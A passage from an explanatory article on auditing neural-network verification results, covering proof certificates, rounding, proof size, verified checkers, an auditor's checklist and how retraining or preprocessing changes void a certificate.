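The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility. If a faulty verifier left the "on" case out of a monotonicity proof, its evidence for the "off" case would still be correct, since the slope there is 1, but the conclusion would be false. The checker must build the inequalities itself from the model file. If it accepts them from the verifier, a bug like the one in average pooling can produce a valid proof about a different network.

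A similar certificate proves a bound on x1 + x2. If both inputs are at most 0.99, adding x1 ≤ 0.99 and x2 ≤ 0.99 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1.98, so the second unit never switches on and the score equals the income. The proof of monotonicity on this domain therefore needs only two multipliers, both equal to 1.

Every number a computer stores is a fraction, so the checker can avoid rounding. In single precision, for example, the threshold of 1.98 is stored as exactly 4,152,361/2,097,152, which is slightly more than 1.98, and the proof for the capped domain still works. The bfloat16 value is lower than 1.98, so the sum would no longer prove that the unit stays off, and the checker would reject the proof.

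Solvers that use rounded numbers often export multipliers that are slightly wrong. For example, 3x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −0.5 have no common solution, but a solver might export the multipliers 0.333 and 1. The weighted sum is then −0.001x ≤ −0.167, and the checker rejects the certificate because x doesn't cancel. If the domain also requires x ≤ 1, adding 0.001 times that inequality repairs the certificate by giving the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.166. A rounding error in the solver can therefore leave the developer without a valid proof, but it can't make a correct checker accept an invalid one.

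### What proofs cost

The size of a proof depends mainly on how many cases the verifier needed. Gokavarapu proves that at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers are needed to show a contradiction among inequalities in d variables. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs, each with a value before and after the ReLU is applied. That makes 610 variables, so each case needs at most 611 multipliers. If the verifier splits the problem into 10,000 cases and each multiplier takes 16 bytes, the proof takes up to about 98 megabytes, which is easy to store. A proof with a hundred million cases could take almost a terabyte. Exact fractions with many digits would take more space, though Gokavarapu describes ways to shorten them, such as dividing out common factors.

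When Marabou's developers added proof production in 2022, they reported only a minimal slowdown on the ACAS Xu networks. The slowdown may be larger for the fastest verifiers, which compute huge numbers of bounds on graphics processors and would have to record how they obtained each bound they rely on. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it doesn't help check results from other tools.

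The competition doesn't yet require tools to support their proofs with evidence that others can check. Ladner and colleagues list this requirement as a longer-term goal, as Kaulen and colleagues did the year before.

A checker can have bugs too, but it is small enough for people to prove correct. Researchers have used Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to rewrite the checker for Marabou's proofs and prove it sound. The robustness certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which checks single outputs, is also formally verified. An auditor who uses a verified checker still has to trust the theorem prover and read the theorem carefully, because a theorem about exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program.

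### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor needs the materials to repeat the verification and to confirm that it applies to the system in use. A document stating that a tool has verified the model is not enough.

| Ask for | What to check |
|---|---|
| The formula and the input domain | The formula matches the rule and refers to the raw application; the system diverts every input outside the domain |
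| The exact model file and the preprocessing code | Both are identical to the files in use |
| The verifier's version and settings | The version has no known bug that affects the model's layers |
| The proof | An independent checker accepts it after building the inequalities from the model file |
| The execution environment | The hardware, libraries, number format and batch size are those the proof assumes, or the margin exceeds a proven limit on rounding |
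| The conditions that void the certificate | They include any retraining and any change to the preprocessing |

The first item matters even if everything else is perfect, because a valid proof of the wrong formula can mislead as badly as a false proof. For the second, the developer can include a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. The auditor then hashes the deployed files and checks that the results match. A vendor that keeps its weights secret could let a mutually trusted third party run the checker.

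Many verifiers can't export a proof. In that case, the auditor can rerun the query with a second verifier that shares no important code with the first, and test both on a model with a planted flaw. For the lender's rule, the auditor could take the certified network and subtract a large multiple of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98) from its score. The score then falls as income rises in one small corner of the full square. If a verifier also certifies this version, the auditor should reject its result for the original. Detecting one planted flaw doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, but the test takes little effort and can use the same kinds of layers as the real model. Zhou and colleagues' training method produces flaws that are harder to find.

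A certificate can remain wholly or partly valid after a change. If the lender narrows the domain, for example by sending more high earners to a loan officer, the old proof still covers every applicant the model scores. If the lender moves the model to new hardware, the proof about the mathematical network remains valid, but the engineer has to repeat the argument about rounding. If someone finds a bug in the verifier, a proof that an independent checker has accepted is unaffected, but a result the verifier reported without a proof is unreliable until the lender reruns the query with a corrected version.

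Retraining always voids the certificate. Changes to preprocessing can void it too, and they are easier to miss because the model file and its hash stay the same. Suppose the lender scales incomes by dividing them by $500,000 and has a proof for scaled incomes up to 0.99. An applicant who earns $450,000 has a scaled income of 0.9. If an engineer changes the divisor to $400,000, that scaled income becomes 1.125, and the proof no longer covers the applicant.
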